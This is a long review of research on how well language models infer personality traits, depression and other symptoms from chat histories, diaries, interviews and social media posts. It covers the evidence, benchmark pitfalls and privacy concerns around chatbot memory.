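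In the Chinese results, GPT-5.4's neuroticism scores correlated with self-reports at .13, which is about what a model could reach by detecting only extraversion. Suppose that self-reported extraversion and neuroticism correlate at −.30, a typical figure. If a model detected extraversion at .46 and reversed that score to estimate neuroticism, its estimate would correlate with self-reported neuroticism at .46 × .30, or .14, provided its errors were unrelated to neuroticism. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 worked this way, but a correlation of .13 is no evidence that it detected neuroticism. A test of discriminant validity would help, by checking whether the model's neuroticism score correlates more strongly with self-reported neuroticism than with self-reported extraversion.

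Models can do better when the texts are richer. In the diary study of psychological problems described earlier, most ratings agreed best with the questionnaire for the same kind of problem. This would not happen if the ratings reflected only a single general impression of the writer.

General models do know how traits go together. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus estimated how strongly people's answers to pairs of questionnaire items would correlate, and did so better than the vast majority of laypeople and academic experts. (The experts came out ahead of both when the researchers took the median of their estimates.)

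In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models the answers of 816 people to a Big Five questionnaire and had them fill in nine other psychological questionnaires as each person would. The models had no examples of how people answer those nine questionnaires. The correlations between scales in the models' answers closely matched those in the people's real answers, with an R² above .88.

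The 88% figure measures how well the models reproduced the relations between the scales across the whole group, not how many of each person's answers they got right. A model could match the pattern well by giving everyone the answers typical of people with their Big Five scores, but it would then be wrong about everyone who isn't typical. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues that shows signs of similar regularity. In that study, GPT-4 answered questionnaires in the role of real people whose personality scores it had, and its answers were more consistent than theirs.

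The models in Liu's study started from a full set of Big Five answers. A chatbot that reads a few pages of someone's writing may have clear evidence of only one trait, and it can build an equally complete profile from that. The profile will sound perceptive because its parts fit together well. But with a correlation of −.30 between extraversion and neuroticism, even a model that has judged someone's extraversion perfectly will be wrong about 40% of the time when it infers from that whether they are more or less neurotic than most people.

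## Reading personality from ordinary chatbot conversations

People in the diary and interview studies talked about themselves, but most chatbot conversations are about practical tasks, such as finding a recipe, writing a cover letter or fixing a spreadsheet formula. When a user asks a chatbot to describe their personality based on past chats, it has to infer the answer mostly from text written to get those tasks done.

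### What the chatbot has to go on

The answer can draw on the current conversation, notes the system has saved about the user, and earlier chats. ChatGPT gained the last two in stages, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026. Saved memories, introduced in April 2024, are short notes that ChatGPT writes during a conversation, originally in response to strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that picks out information from past chats. The 2026 version combines many chats into one picture of the user and updates it as time passes.

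Users can read a summary of this picture and correct it. They can also see which stored information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. They can turn off saved memories and references to past chats separately, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. Someone who has turned both off and asks for a personality profile in a new chat gets a verdict based on the question itself.

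*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed look at saved memories. It analysed 2,050 entries in ChatGPT data that 80 users had donated. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without an explicit request. GPT-4o labelled 52% of all the entries as having psychological content, and its labels mostly matched the researchers' own on a smaller sample. Of the entries with psychological content, 73% recorded something the user wanted or preferred, and 14% recorded an emotion.

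It is hard to infer someone's personality from what they want, because a trait describes how a person usually behaves. One entry in the study reads "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation." That user could be badly disorganised, or very disciplined but never satisfied.

GPT-4o judged that 77% of entries stated or paraphrased the user's words and another 14% followed logically from them. The remaining 9% had weak support or none, though some of these came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. In one case, a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user could have been choosing music for someone else.

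A personality verdict goes further than such notes. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, the facts extracted from a user's messages, from inference, the conclusions a model draws that the user never stated. If someone asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, the request is a fact, but a model can also infer something about their health, their position at work and how they get on with their manager. Any mistake in the stored facts carries over into the conclusions, and a user who sees only the finished profile can't easily trace it.

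Requests for help are weak evidence of personality because very different people make the same request. A student who asks for a revision timetable may be methodical or desperate. A direct question works better because everyone has to answer it. If ten people explain what they do when a friend cancels at the last minute, their answers reveal something about how they differ, but most chat histories contain nothing about cancelled plans.

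### Fifteen messages and three chatbots

*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) measured how much a chatbot's questions matter. In February 2024, 566 Americans each exchanged 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot and then filled in the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. They knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about.

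Each participant got one of three chatbots. The first was told to work out the user's Big Five traits through natural conversation without revealing that it was doing so. The second was told to get to know the user as if they had just met. The third had only the standard instruction "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers asked about half of the participants to have a real conversation and the rest to use the chatbot as they normally would. GPT-4 then rated each transcript three times, scoring the user from 1 to 5 on every trait, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

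| The chatbot's task | Mean r, users asked to converse | Mean r, users free to do as they liked | Mean r, both groups | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out the user's traits | .438 | .448 | .443 | 65% |
| Get to know the user | .248 | .188 | .218 | 57% |
| Be a helpful assistant | .126 | .109 | .117 | 54% |

The condition closest to everyday use was the one with the assistant and users who were free to do as they liked. The mean correlation there was .109. Correlations were highest for neuroticism (.19) and agreeableness (.18) and below .09 for the other three traits. Peters and colleagues report that the two highest are significantly above zero, but they used one-sided tests. The group had only about 90 people, and the two-sided 95% interval includes zero for all five traits. A verdict from such a conversation is barely better than chance, and the study can't rule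 out that it is no better.

Personality was hardly easier to judge in users told to have a real conversation with the assistant than in those told to give it tasks, presumably because the assistant seldom asked them anything. Users rated the quality of its questions at about 4 on a seven-point scale, compared with almost 6 for the chatbot meant to find out their traits. They found that chatbot no less natural or pleasant than the one meant only to get to know them, so a chatbot can question someone about their personality without spoiling the conversation.

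Someone who wants a personality profile would therefore probably get a more accurate one if the chatbot interviewed them than if it read their old chats. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same people.

GPT-4 also scored people too low on every trait. Across all the set-ups, its scores were below people's own by about 0.4 points for openness, 1.2 for extraversion and 1.6 for neuroticism. If participants rated their own neuroticism near the middle of the scale, GPT-4's average would have been around 1.5, where 1 is the lowest possible score, meaning it rated nearly everyone as very calm.

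The models that scored letters and interviews mostly erred in the other direction on agreeableness and conscientiousness. The difference may arise because GPT-4 treated missing evidence as evidence of a low score. A conversation about spreadsheets contains no signs of sociability or anxiety, and a reader who has to give a number may well choose a low one for both extraversion and neuroticism. Peters and colleagues don't report the errors separately for each chatbot, so this is a guess.

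They consider their correlations a lower bound because their prompts were simple, the conversations were short, and people who bring a chatbot a real problem may reveal more than people paid to use one in a study. Of these reasons, conversation length matters most for someone with months of chats. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports a median of 427 messages per user in its sample of ChatGPT histories, about 28 times as many as in the experiment.

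The rule given earlier for averaging several models can also be used to estimate roughly how much a longer history could help. Suppose a model scores each stretch of 15 messages separately, and each score correlates with self-report at .109, as in the experiment. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of two stretches, the average over 28 stretches would correlate with self-report at about .30 when ρ is .10, and at about .19 when ρ is .30. Both values of ρ are guesses, but they suggest that a long history could make a verdict useful, though still not good. If the verdict correlated with self-report at .30, it would be on the correct side of the median for about 60% of people.

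No one appears to have repeated the assistant set-up with a current model. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) scored people from guided conversations, which is closer to the set-up in which the chatbot asks the questions. A stronger model might not help much, since several recent ones could infer almost nothing about personality even from the interviews that Zhu and colleagues gave them.

### What 668 real histories revealed

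The largest test on real chats is *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026). The ETH Zurich researchers collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 users in the United States and Britain, who also took a personality test. The users had written the messages for their own purposes, so the study avoids the artificial setting of the 2024 experiment.

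Cögendez and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019 that can classify text but can't hold a conversation, to put users into one of three classes on each trait. They did not test what ChatGPT itself would say about the users. A chatbot that someone asks about their personality is much better at interpreting text, but it has no chats with known test results to learn from. The result therefore shows that the chats contain some information about personality, but not how much of it a chatbot would find.

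The press article *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) gives the main finding as an accuracy of up to 61%. That number means little without a baseline, the accuracy someone could reach without reading the chats. If users are split evenly among three classes, random guessing is right 33% of the time, and 61% is a big improvement. But if 60% of users are in the middle class, labeling everyone average is right 60% of the time.

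The researchers' summary instead gives a relative gain for extraversion, with accuracy 44% higher than the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. This has the opposite problem, because it gives the improvement without the baseline. The table shows what the two figures would mean for different baselines.

| Baseline accuracy | Gain if accuracy is 61% | Accuracy after a 44% relative gain |
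|---|---|---|
| 33% | 28 points | 48% |
| 40% | 21 points | 58% |
| 50% | 11 points | 72% |
| 60% | 1 point | 86% |

If no result in the study was above 61%, the baseline for extraversion can't have been higher than about 42%, since raising anything larger by 44% would exceed 61%. With three equal classes, the baseline would be 33% and the accuracy 48%. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation of .47 with self-report would put the same share of people in the correct third. That would match the result from the chatbot designed to discover people's traits, and would be respectable.

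It would also be the result for one trait in one kind of chat. Cögendez and colleagues say their classifiers did better than random "in multiple cases", which implies that in others they did not. The best result from many combinations of trait and topic also tends to look better than it is, because luck partly determines which one ranks first.

Conversations about friends and partners revealed the most about extraversion, which makes sense because people asking for advice on these relationships have to describe how they deal with others. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) reports that chats about religion revealed conscientiousness. News reports disagree about which traits were easiest to predict overall. Desmarais lists agreeableness and emotional stability as the easiest and conscientiousness as the hardest, while RBC-Ukraine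 lists extraversion and neuroticism as the easiest. Both could be right if one ranks traits by accuracy and the other by improvement over the baseline. For instance, agreeableness would show high accuracy but little improvement if most users fell into the same class.

Desmarais also reports that predictions were better for users with longer histories. This fits the calculation above, but heavy users may differ from light users in other ways, such as discussing more personal matters with the chatbot.

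The revealing topics take up a small part of most chat histories. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used a language model to help sort 1.24 million messages from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, using Cögendez and colleagues' list of 20 kinds of personal information. They found something personal in 34.5% of the messages, most often about work or education. Messages about the user's mental state, personality or mood made up 11.6% of the personal ones, or 4% of all messages. Family life and relationships came to little more than 1%.

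### When the model fills the gaps

Zaman and Garimella's main experiment shows where a model's answers can come from when a chat history contains little evidence. They took the histories of 1,057 users and removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, infer each user's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages.

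The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, classifying 165 of the 360 women as men. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct age group. It failed to identify a quarter of the Nigerians and nearly half of the Pakistanis, often placing them in the United States or Britain.

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the short explanations the model gave for its answers and found four recurring assumptions: that people who discuss technical topics are men, that people with technical skill are Westerners, that people who write fluent English are American, and that people with up-to-date interests are young. For example, the model placed a user over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software in a younger age group. A model's stated reasons are not always what produced its answer, but here the errors follow the same pattern as the reasons.

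These assumptions are somewhat useful on average. The model got the gender right for about 76% of users, while calling everyone a man would have been right for 66%. It hardly ever guessed "45 or over", but this barely lowered its overall accuracy because only 6% of users are that old. The method does well overall by assuming that people are typical of their group, so it gets those who aren't wrong, such as women who write software.

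The scores above are for complete histories, so half of the women remained misidentified even after the model had read everything they had written. Among users for whom the model eventually settled on the correct gender, the first 5% of the history was enough for half of them. For half of the women in this group, it took the first 20%.

This experiment tested demographics, not personality, so its error rates can't be read as error rates for traits. But models could make similar mistakes with traits, which are harder to check than age and leave as much room for assumptions. A model could take a history full of code as a sign that the user is introverted, just as it takes it as a sign that the user is male. No one has tested whether models do this with real chat histories.

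The closest evidence on personality is mildly reassuring. Peters and colleagues compared the accuracy of GPT-4's trait scores between men and women, younger and older people, white and non-white participants, and people with more and less education or income. Only two of the 25 differences in correlation were statistically significant, close to the one or two expected by chance. The gap between GPT-4's scores and people's own ratings varied a little more between groups. GPT-4 rated younger people's neuroticism 1.7 points lower than they did themselves, and older people's 1.4 points lower. However, all the participants lived in the United States, and the assumptions identified by Zaman and Garimella work best for Americans.

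### Health details in chats and memory

Users often state health information outright, so a chatbot may have it on record without inferring anything. Zaman and Hoque analysed the same 1,057 users' histories and found personal health information in 21% of 179,057 conversations. Their definition was very broad. The largest category, about 40% of these disclosures, was details such as age, gender or occupation that people gave as context for a health question. Another 8%, or under 2% of all conversations, concerned stigmatised conditions, a category covering mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections and drug use.

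A model labelled 41% of 7,051 saved memories as containing health information, but this figure is even less reliable. The same model rated 82% of all entries as posing no health-privacy risk, so more than half of the entries it had counted as health information must have been in the no-risk group. Dash and colleagues used a narrower, legal definition of sensitive data and found it in 7% of entries. Health appeared in 61% of those, or about 4% of the total. They also note that OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information such as health details unless the user asked. Even so, 35% of their participants had some health information in memory.

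The wording of memory entries matters as much as their number. Zaman and Hoque give examples in which a passing complaint was stored as a lasting fact about the user, such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". If a low mood during a bad week were stored this way, a chatbot later asked for a personality profile could report it as a trait. Dash and colleagues quote the entry "User has been feeling lonely at times", which doesn't show whether this was true for a fortnight or for ten years.

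Zaman and Hoque conclude that memory selectively turns temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits, but their counts don't support the word "selectively". Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations and only 4% of those in memory. High-risk material was equally common in both, at 3.6%. The examples show that memory can turn symptoms into traits, but there is no measure of how often it does.

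The data also come from the older system of saved memories. OpenAI says the 2026 system revises entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. But a bout of anxiety usually has no scheduled end, so the system has little basis for updating a note about one unless the user mentions that it is over.

None of these studies measured how accurately a chatbot infers an illness from someone's history. They counted what people disclosed and what ChatGPT stored.

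### How people react to what a model infers

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own chat histories. Their tool extracted facts from a person's messages, then drew conclusions about identity, psychological traits, interests, habits, relationships and goals, linking each conclusion to the messages behind it. For each kind of conclusion, participants chose one that stood out to them, and the tool added the one it had scored as most sensitive among the rest. Participants rated the resulting 215 conclusions on five-point scales.

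Most people were more curious than upset. Their average rating for "interested" was 4.3, compared with 1.7 for both "upset" and "afraid". One participant described the tool as "almost like a journal" and had noticed things about their behaviour that they had missed when looking through the chats themselves.

Participants rated 77% of the conclusions as accurate. This figure can't be compared with the correlations above, because nobody checked the conclusions against a questionnaire or an outside observer's judgment. Participants had also picked half of the material they judged. The conclusions covered not only traits but also interests and goals, which people mention openly in chats.

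Still, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. They were bothered far more often by conclusions they considered inaccurate. They were uncomfortable with 22 of the about 34 conclusions they rated low for accuracy, but with only 15 of the 166 they considered accurate. Some of this difference may exist because participants rated conclusions as inaccurate when they disliked them.

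In most of the errors participants described, the tool misjudged whom a piece of information was about or how typical it was of them. It treated a detail from a job advertisement that one participant had pasted in as a fact about them, and it gave another participant someone else's name. A third wanted to reply "I only asked you one time" after the tool described a single request as a lasting habit.

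Participants found accurate conclusions unwelcome for different reasons. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Another was uneasy about a correct conclusion about gender identity because of the political climate. Participants were less comfortable with intrusive conclusions when they were also surprising, giving them an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for intrusive conclusions they expected. One woman did not dispute the tool's conclusion that she might be socially isolated, but she hadn't realised that her earlier conversations could lead to it.

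The participants' comfort also depended on who would use the conclusions. They were fairly comfortable with the AI company using them to improve conversations (3.8 out of 5), but much less comfortable with advertisers (2.6) or outside services that act on a user's behalf (2.3) using them. Eighteen volunteers, most of them daily chatbot users, can't represent users in general. People disturbed by the idea of a chatbot profiling them were probably less likely to sign up.

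## Rating symptoms and distress from a person's words

Someone who asks a chatbot how depressed they sound wants a severity rating. Severity can change from one day to the next, so the text has to come from the period being rated. Last year's letters may be nearly as good as this week's for judging how extraverted a person is, but they are little help in judging whether that person's mood is low now. Unlike a diagnosis, a severity rating needs no cut-off, so a model that gives higher scores to worse weeks is useful even if no score separates illness from health.

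### One minute of talk a day

Ringwald and colleagues tested severity ratings on the diaries described earlier, which Wright and colleagues had already used to score personality. The 108 participants were aged 18 to 40, and the researchers had aimed for equal numbers with and without a history of mental health treatment. The instructions asked participants to say how they had behaved and felt during each day's event, without steering them toward symptoms. The average entry had only 120 words.

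The six models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each entry from 0 to 100 in five domains: negative affectivity (anxiety, low mood and similar distress), detachment (withdrawal from other people), disinhibition (impulsiveness), antagonism (hostility or callousness) and anankastia (rigid perfectionism and excessive self-control).

The prompt named one domain, listed its signs and instructed the model to respond as if it were the participant. The model had to estimate from the context how strongly that person had probably felt or shown the problem. It was therefore predicting a self-report, which suits a comparison with questionnaires. A user who asks "How bad do I sound?" wants an outsider's opinion, which could differ from the self-report.

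Negative affectivity was the easiest domain to rate. Its ratings correlated with the daily questionnaire at .61 between people and .43 from day to day within one person. The weakest day-to-day correlation for any domain was .20. The average correlation between people was .42, which by the formula given earlier means that 64% of them would be rated on the correct side of the median. The day-to-day average was .28, which means that 59% of a person's days would be rated on the correct side of their own median, so an app that tracked someone's problems this way would often show a bad day as a good one.

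The .42 also depends on having about 15 entries per person. The ratings' split-half reliability of .70 gives an idea of what a single entry is worth. If R is the reliability of n entries together, then

reliability of one entry = R / (n − (n − 1)R)

With n = 15 and R = .70, this comes to .13. (If the .70 applies to only half of each person's entries, n is 7.5 and the result is .24.) The correlation with a person's usual level then falls from .42 to .42 × √.13, or .15. Using .24 instead of .13 gives .20. A verdict based on one paragraph about a user's day is therefore a poor guide to how they generally are.

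A rating can agree with a questionnaire and still measure something slightly different. To check for this, Ringwald and colleagues correlated both the models' ratings and the self-reports with 48 other measures, such as attachment style and interpersonal problems, and compared the two patterns. The patterns differed most for antagonism and anankastia. People whom the models rated high in antagonism tended to be less narcissistic and impulsive than people who rated themselves high. The researchers suggest that people admit to such behaviour when a questionnaire asks about it but seldom mention it when they talk about their day. People whom the models rated high in anankastia tended to have lower energy and less positive emotion than people who rated themselves high.

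For day-to-day changes, the two patterns were nearly identical, with an average correlation of .95. But this comparison used only seven measures, including mood and stress. A rating that captured only how bad the day was might have matched almost as well.

Doctoral trainees in clinical psychology had also interviewed the participants before the diaries began. The last column of the table refers to symptoms of depression, generalised anxiety, social anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, added together.

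| Domain rated by the models | Correlation with the interview rating of that domain | Correlation with emotional symptoms in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Negative affectivity | .54 | .60 |
| Detachment | .28 | no clear link |
| Disinhibition | .32 | .50 |
| Antagonism | below .15 | .32 |
| Anankastia | below .15 | .30 |

In the last three domains, the ratings were more closely related to emotional symptoms than to the problem they were meant to measure, so someone with a high disinhibition score may simply be unhappy. The questionnaires had a similar weakness, since participants' daily reports of antagonism and anankastia correlated with the interview ratings at less than .12.

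The disinhibition ratings also had no significant link with alcohol and drug problems (.18). This may be because GPT-5 counted some drinking toward negative affectivity instead. In one explanation, it classed drinking alone when feeling low as a way of avoiding distress, which is part of that trait. That reading is sensible, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached the score.

### Compared with friends and family

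Ringwald and colleagues conclude that the models' ratings matched people's views of themselves as closely as the judgements of close friends, family and skilled clinicians do. Like the similar claim about personality scores, this relies on earlier studies with different participants, whose self-reports of psychological problems correlated at .43 to .45 with reports from people who knew them.

That benchmark depends heavily on the forms people fill in. *Multiple Informants Are Needed to Assess Adult Psychopathology*, from ASEBA, which publishes such forms, summarizes a 2005 meta-analysis by Achenbach and colleagues. When both people answered similar questions, the average correlation was .43 for emotional problems, .44 for outward problems such as aggression, and .68 for substance use. When they filled in different instruments, the average was only .30. *Collateral reports and cross-informant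 agreement about adult psychopathology in 14 societies* reports an average of .47 for parallel forms in about 8,300 pairs. For negative affectivity alone, agreement was .59 among the 47 patients in *Facilitating clinical application of a dimensional model for personality disorders*, close to the models' .61.

The models' .42 is higher than the .30 that friends and relatives achieve with different instruments, which might be the fairer benchmark because the models did not answer the participants' 81 questions. But the models had two advantages over friends and relatives. The .42 is free of some day-to-day noise that remains in ordinary correlations between two people's forms, and the ratings covered exactly the same days as the questionnaire. When the researchers instead used a questionnaire from before the diary period, the average correlation fell to .28, about the same as for friends and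 relatives.

As with personality, even if a model's ratings correlated with questionnaire scores as strongly as a friend's did, the model might not have as much insight as the friend. Someone who doesn't notice how sharply they treat their colleagues won't mention it in a diary or a questionnaire, and a friend who disagrees with both may be right.

### Ten models and 108 clinicians

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 108 clinicians, mostly doctors still training as psychiatrists. A trained actor improvised the part of a patient in three interviews, one each for depression, mania and schizophrenia. The clinicians each watched at least one interview on video, and the models read the transcripts. Both rated the 100 symptoms in the AMDP system, which is common in German-speaking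 psychiatry, as absent, present or not assessable. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the correct ratings.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 72% of ratings correct. The average clinician got 68%, but individual results ranged from 36% to 89%. GPT-5.1 scored 81% on the depression interview, 76% on mania and 60% on schizophrenia, compared with 79%, 68% and 58% for the clinicians. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The ten models averaged only 61% under the same conditions, and the weakest got 49%. Picking the best of ten models on the same three interviews also inflates the winner's score, as the researchers acknowledge.

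GPT-5.1's ratings came from a majority vote over three runs, while the 68% is an average across individual clinicians. A more even comparison uses the clinicians' most common answer to each item as their joint rating. By the study's error counts, 69 of those 300 joint ratings were wrong, so 77% were correct.

| Correct rating | Rating given | Errors by GPT-5.1 | Errors by clinicians jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
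| Not assessable | Absent or present | 33 | 44 |
| Absent or present | Not assessable | 37 | 5 |
| Absent | Present | 9 | 14 |
| Present | Absent | 5 | 6 |

Lenz and colleagues describe the two error patterns as opposite, with clinicians inferring too much and GPT-5.1 withholding ratings too often. The table clearly shows the second pattern. But GPT-5.1 also rated 33 symptoms that the interview gave no basis for judging, so it was far from consistently cautious. It was also explicitly given the option "not assessable", which users rarely offer when they ask a chatbot for a score.

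Because the errors differed, the researchers simulated using GPT-5.1 to settle disagreements between pairs of clinicians. It chose correctly in 69% of cases for depression, 71% for mania and 52% for schizophrenia. Board-certified clinicians in the same role were correct in 63%, 68% and 59%, although only three of them had rated the schizophrenia interview. The study used only one actor and three conversations, so it can't establish how well GPT-5.1 or the clinicians would do with real patients.

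### Symptoms that nobody asked about

In a larger study of real patients, *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini rate interviews with 409 people at high risk of psychosis. Clinicians had rated the same patients on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS), which scores 24 symptoms from 1 (absent) to 7. Some interviews were semi-structured and asked about experiences such as hallucinations, while others were open conversations.

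In the English-language interviews, the model's total scores correlated with the clinicians' at .58 for the semi-structured interviews and .39 for the open ones. In the open interviews, the model also rated patients as much healthier than the clinicians did, with an average score of 28 compared with 38. A person with no symptoms scores 24, so the model's average was only about 4 points above that minimum, compared with about 14 for the clinicians.

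In open conversations, the model most underrated anxiety, depression, guilt, suspiciousness and hallucinations. Patients may not mention these symptoms unless someone asks, and the model treated unmentioned symptoms as absent. For the same reason, a model could easily underrate depression in someone who pastes in a few emails.

The study's concordance figures give the opposite impression. Concordance is the share of symptoms on which two ratings differ by no more than one point, and it was .88 for the open conversations and .84 for the semi-structured interviews. But when most symptoms are absent or mild, a model can score high by rating nearly every symptom as absent.

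Chen and colleagues also write that the model approached the reliability of human raters. For the semi-structured interviews, they report an intraclass correlation of .73, compared with .70 between human raters in a 1993 study. But their version of this measure estimates the reliability of two ratings averaged together, and the equivalent for single ratings is about .57. The 1993 study did not specify which version it used, so the model may have matched the human raters or fallen well short of them.

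Tracking change was harder still. For 153 patients with at least two interviews, the researchers compared the model with a rule that repeated the patient's previous score. The rule had a typical error of 7.2 points. The model did worse than the rule when it had only the latest transcript, but better when it also had the previous score. Adding the previous transcript reduced the model's typical error to 6.3 points.

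Information from earlier sessions can also make estimates less accurate, however. *EmoTrack* (2026), which estimated depression scores from counselling sessions, found that information from the previous session reduced errors by 6% to 9% when severity had stayed the same. It increased errors by 2% to 3% after a change of five points or more, when an accurate estimate would matter most. Total scores can also hide change, because someone may sleep better while feeling more hopeless. *LongCounsel-8* (2026), a set of tests for tracking depression across counselling sessions, therefore scores changes in each symptom separately.

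### When the questions give the answer away

Some studies report high agreement between models and depression scores. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, ChatGPT-4o scored interviews with ten actors on the Hamilton depression scale, and the reliability of its totals was .97, compared with .99 for experts. *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation* reports accuracies of 79% to 88% for single symptoms on another clinical scale. In both cases, the model read interviews meant to produce the scores it had to predict. If an interviewer asks about sleep and the patient describes lying awake until four, the sleep item is easy to score.

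Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured how much this matters. They recruited 110 people at a university and interviewed each of them twice. In one interview, people were asked directly about their symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. In the other, they talked about their life more broadly, including education, relationships, health and plans. Three models then estimated the number of symptoms from each transcript, and the researchers compared these estimates with the score from the symptom interview. The models also estimated each person's score on the PHQ-9, a separate questionnaire.

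| Model | Symptom interview, its own score | Life history, same score | Symptom interview, PHQ-9 | Life history, PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | .90 | .57 | .53 | .55 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .56 | .54 | .49 |
| Llama 3 70B | .88 | .63 | .50 | .51 |

The symptom interview no longer had an advantage when the models had to predict a score from another source. Li and colleagues argue that the correlations near .90 show only that a model can act as a second scorer of the same interview. The correlations of .56 to .63 are a better guide to what it can detect in other kinds of talk, and they are high for this field. They may still be somewhat inflated because the life-history interview asked about sleep, eating and mental health history, although leaving out the sleep or appetite item made little difference.

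The models were much less accurate about individual symptoms. From the life histories, GPT-4 Turbo identified 40% of the symptoms that people had reported in the symptom interview, and 37% of the symptoms it named had been reported there. In one case it took "Some days I just drink coffee" as a sign of disturbed appetite. It also tended to mistake past distress for current distress, so it could attribute symptoms to people who had described recovering from them. It missed some symptoms unavoidably, because the person had never mentioned them in the life history.

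Interviewers' questions can also reveal whether a person is depressed. Most research on detecting depression from interviews uses one collection, DAIC. Those interviews, or data derived from them, produced 73 of the 129 results in a review by Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*. In the best-known part, DAIC-WOZ, an animated interviewer called Ellie talks to 189 people while a human operator in another room chooses what she says from a list of 191 prompts. The participants' PHQ-8 scores determine who counts as depressed.

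Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained two kinds of model to detect depression using only the lines of Ellie, the interviewer. Their F1 scores, averaged over depressed and non-depressed people, were .88 and .84. The same models trained only on the participants' answers scored .85 and .72. The evaluation set had just 35 people, so the gap between .88 and .85 amounts to about one person. It is still surprising that the models could detect depression from the interviewer's questions alone.

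Ellie asked some participants whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression. If they said yes, she asked follow-up questions, such as whether they still went to therapy or why they had stopped. A model can learn to identify many of the depressed participants from these follow-up questions alone. When the researchers trained one of the models on only the first half of each interview, which came before most of these questions, its F1 score fell from .84 to .60.

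Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same problem in two other collections. In Italian interviews, one model scored .98 from the interviewers' words and .79 from the participants', even though the interviewers had been told to say very little. On 47 DAIC-WOZ interviews not used to develop the models, one type of model still did slightly better with Ellie's lines (.62 against .59), but the other did better with the participants' words (.68 against .53). All four scores were lower than on the development data, where the model that scored .59 had reached .85.

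A general chatbot can draw the same conclusion from a question about therapy, even though it has not learned the quirks of this collection. The conclusion may be reasonable, because people who have had depression are more likely to have it again. But a model that repeats an old diagnosis gives no new information to the person who mentioned it.

The review's overall figures need the same caution. Fisher and colleagues took the best model from each study and found an average accuracy of 80%, with 84% for structured clinical interviews and 75% for answers to open-ended questions. In the DAIC-WOZ training data, 77 of 107 people are not depressed, so a model that called everyone healthy would be right 72% of the time. For the studies that allowed it, the reviewers also averaged sensitivity and specificity, which removes the advantage of always guessing the more common answer, and the result was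 71%.

Predicting exact scores is no easier. *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) used a language model to extract signs of depression from the DAIC-WOZ interviews and predicted PHQ-8 scores with an average error of 2.91 points. An error of that size could turn a score of 8 into 11, which is above the usual threshold of 10.

### Labels from users' own statements

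Social media offers far more text than interviews do, but few of its users have taken a depression questionnaire for researchers, so many data sets rely on what people write about themselves. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes one with posts from 9,921 Reddit users who had written something like "I was diagnosed with depression" and from 107,316 users for comparison.

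Checks on such labels can sound more reassuring than they are. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) describes a Twitter data set in which a clinical psychologist judged 99.2% of 500 sampled tweets to be correctly labelled. The psychologist checked whether each tweet disclosed a diagnosis, which is much easier than finding out whether its writer had the disorder. *MATCHA* (2026), a collection of Chinese posts, reports a precision of 95.8% for labels assigned by a language model. Its creators note that their check did not measure diagnostic accuracy either.

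A label based on a person's mention of a diagnosis doesn't show when they were ill. Someone who wrote about a diagnosis in 2015 may have been well for years, and someone in the comparison group may be severely depressed without ever having seen a doctor. A model trained on these labels learns to recognise people who talk about having a diagnosis. That group overlaps with people who are depressed now, but nobody knows by how much.

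The model can also take a shortcut if posts about the diagnosis remain in the text. To prevent this, *SMHD* (2018), a Reddit collection covering nine conditions, leaves out diagnosed users' posts in mental health forums and any of their other posts that contain mental health terms, according to *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders* (2026). The remaining posts are ordinary talk about other subjects, which makes the test harder and more informative.

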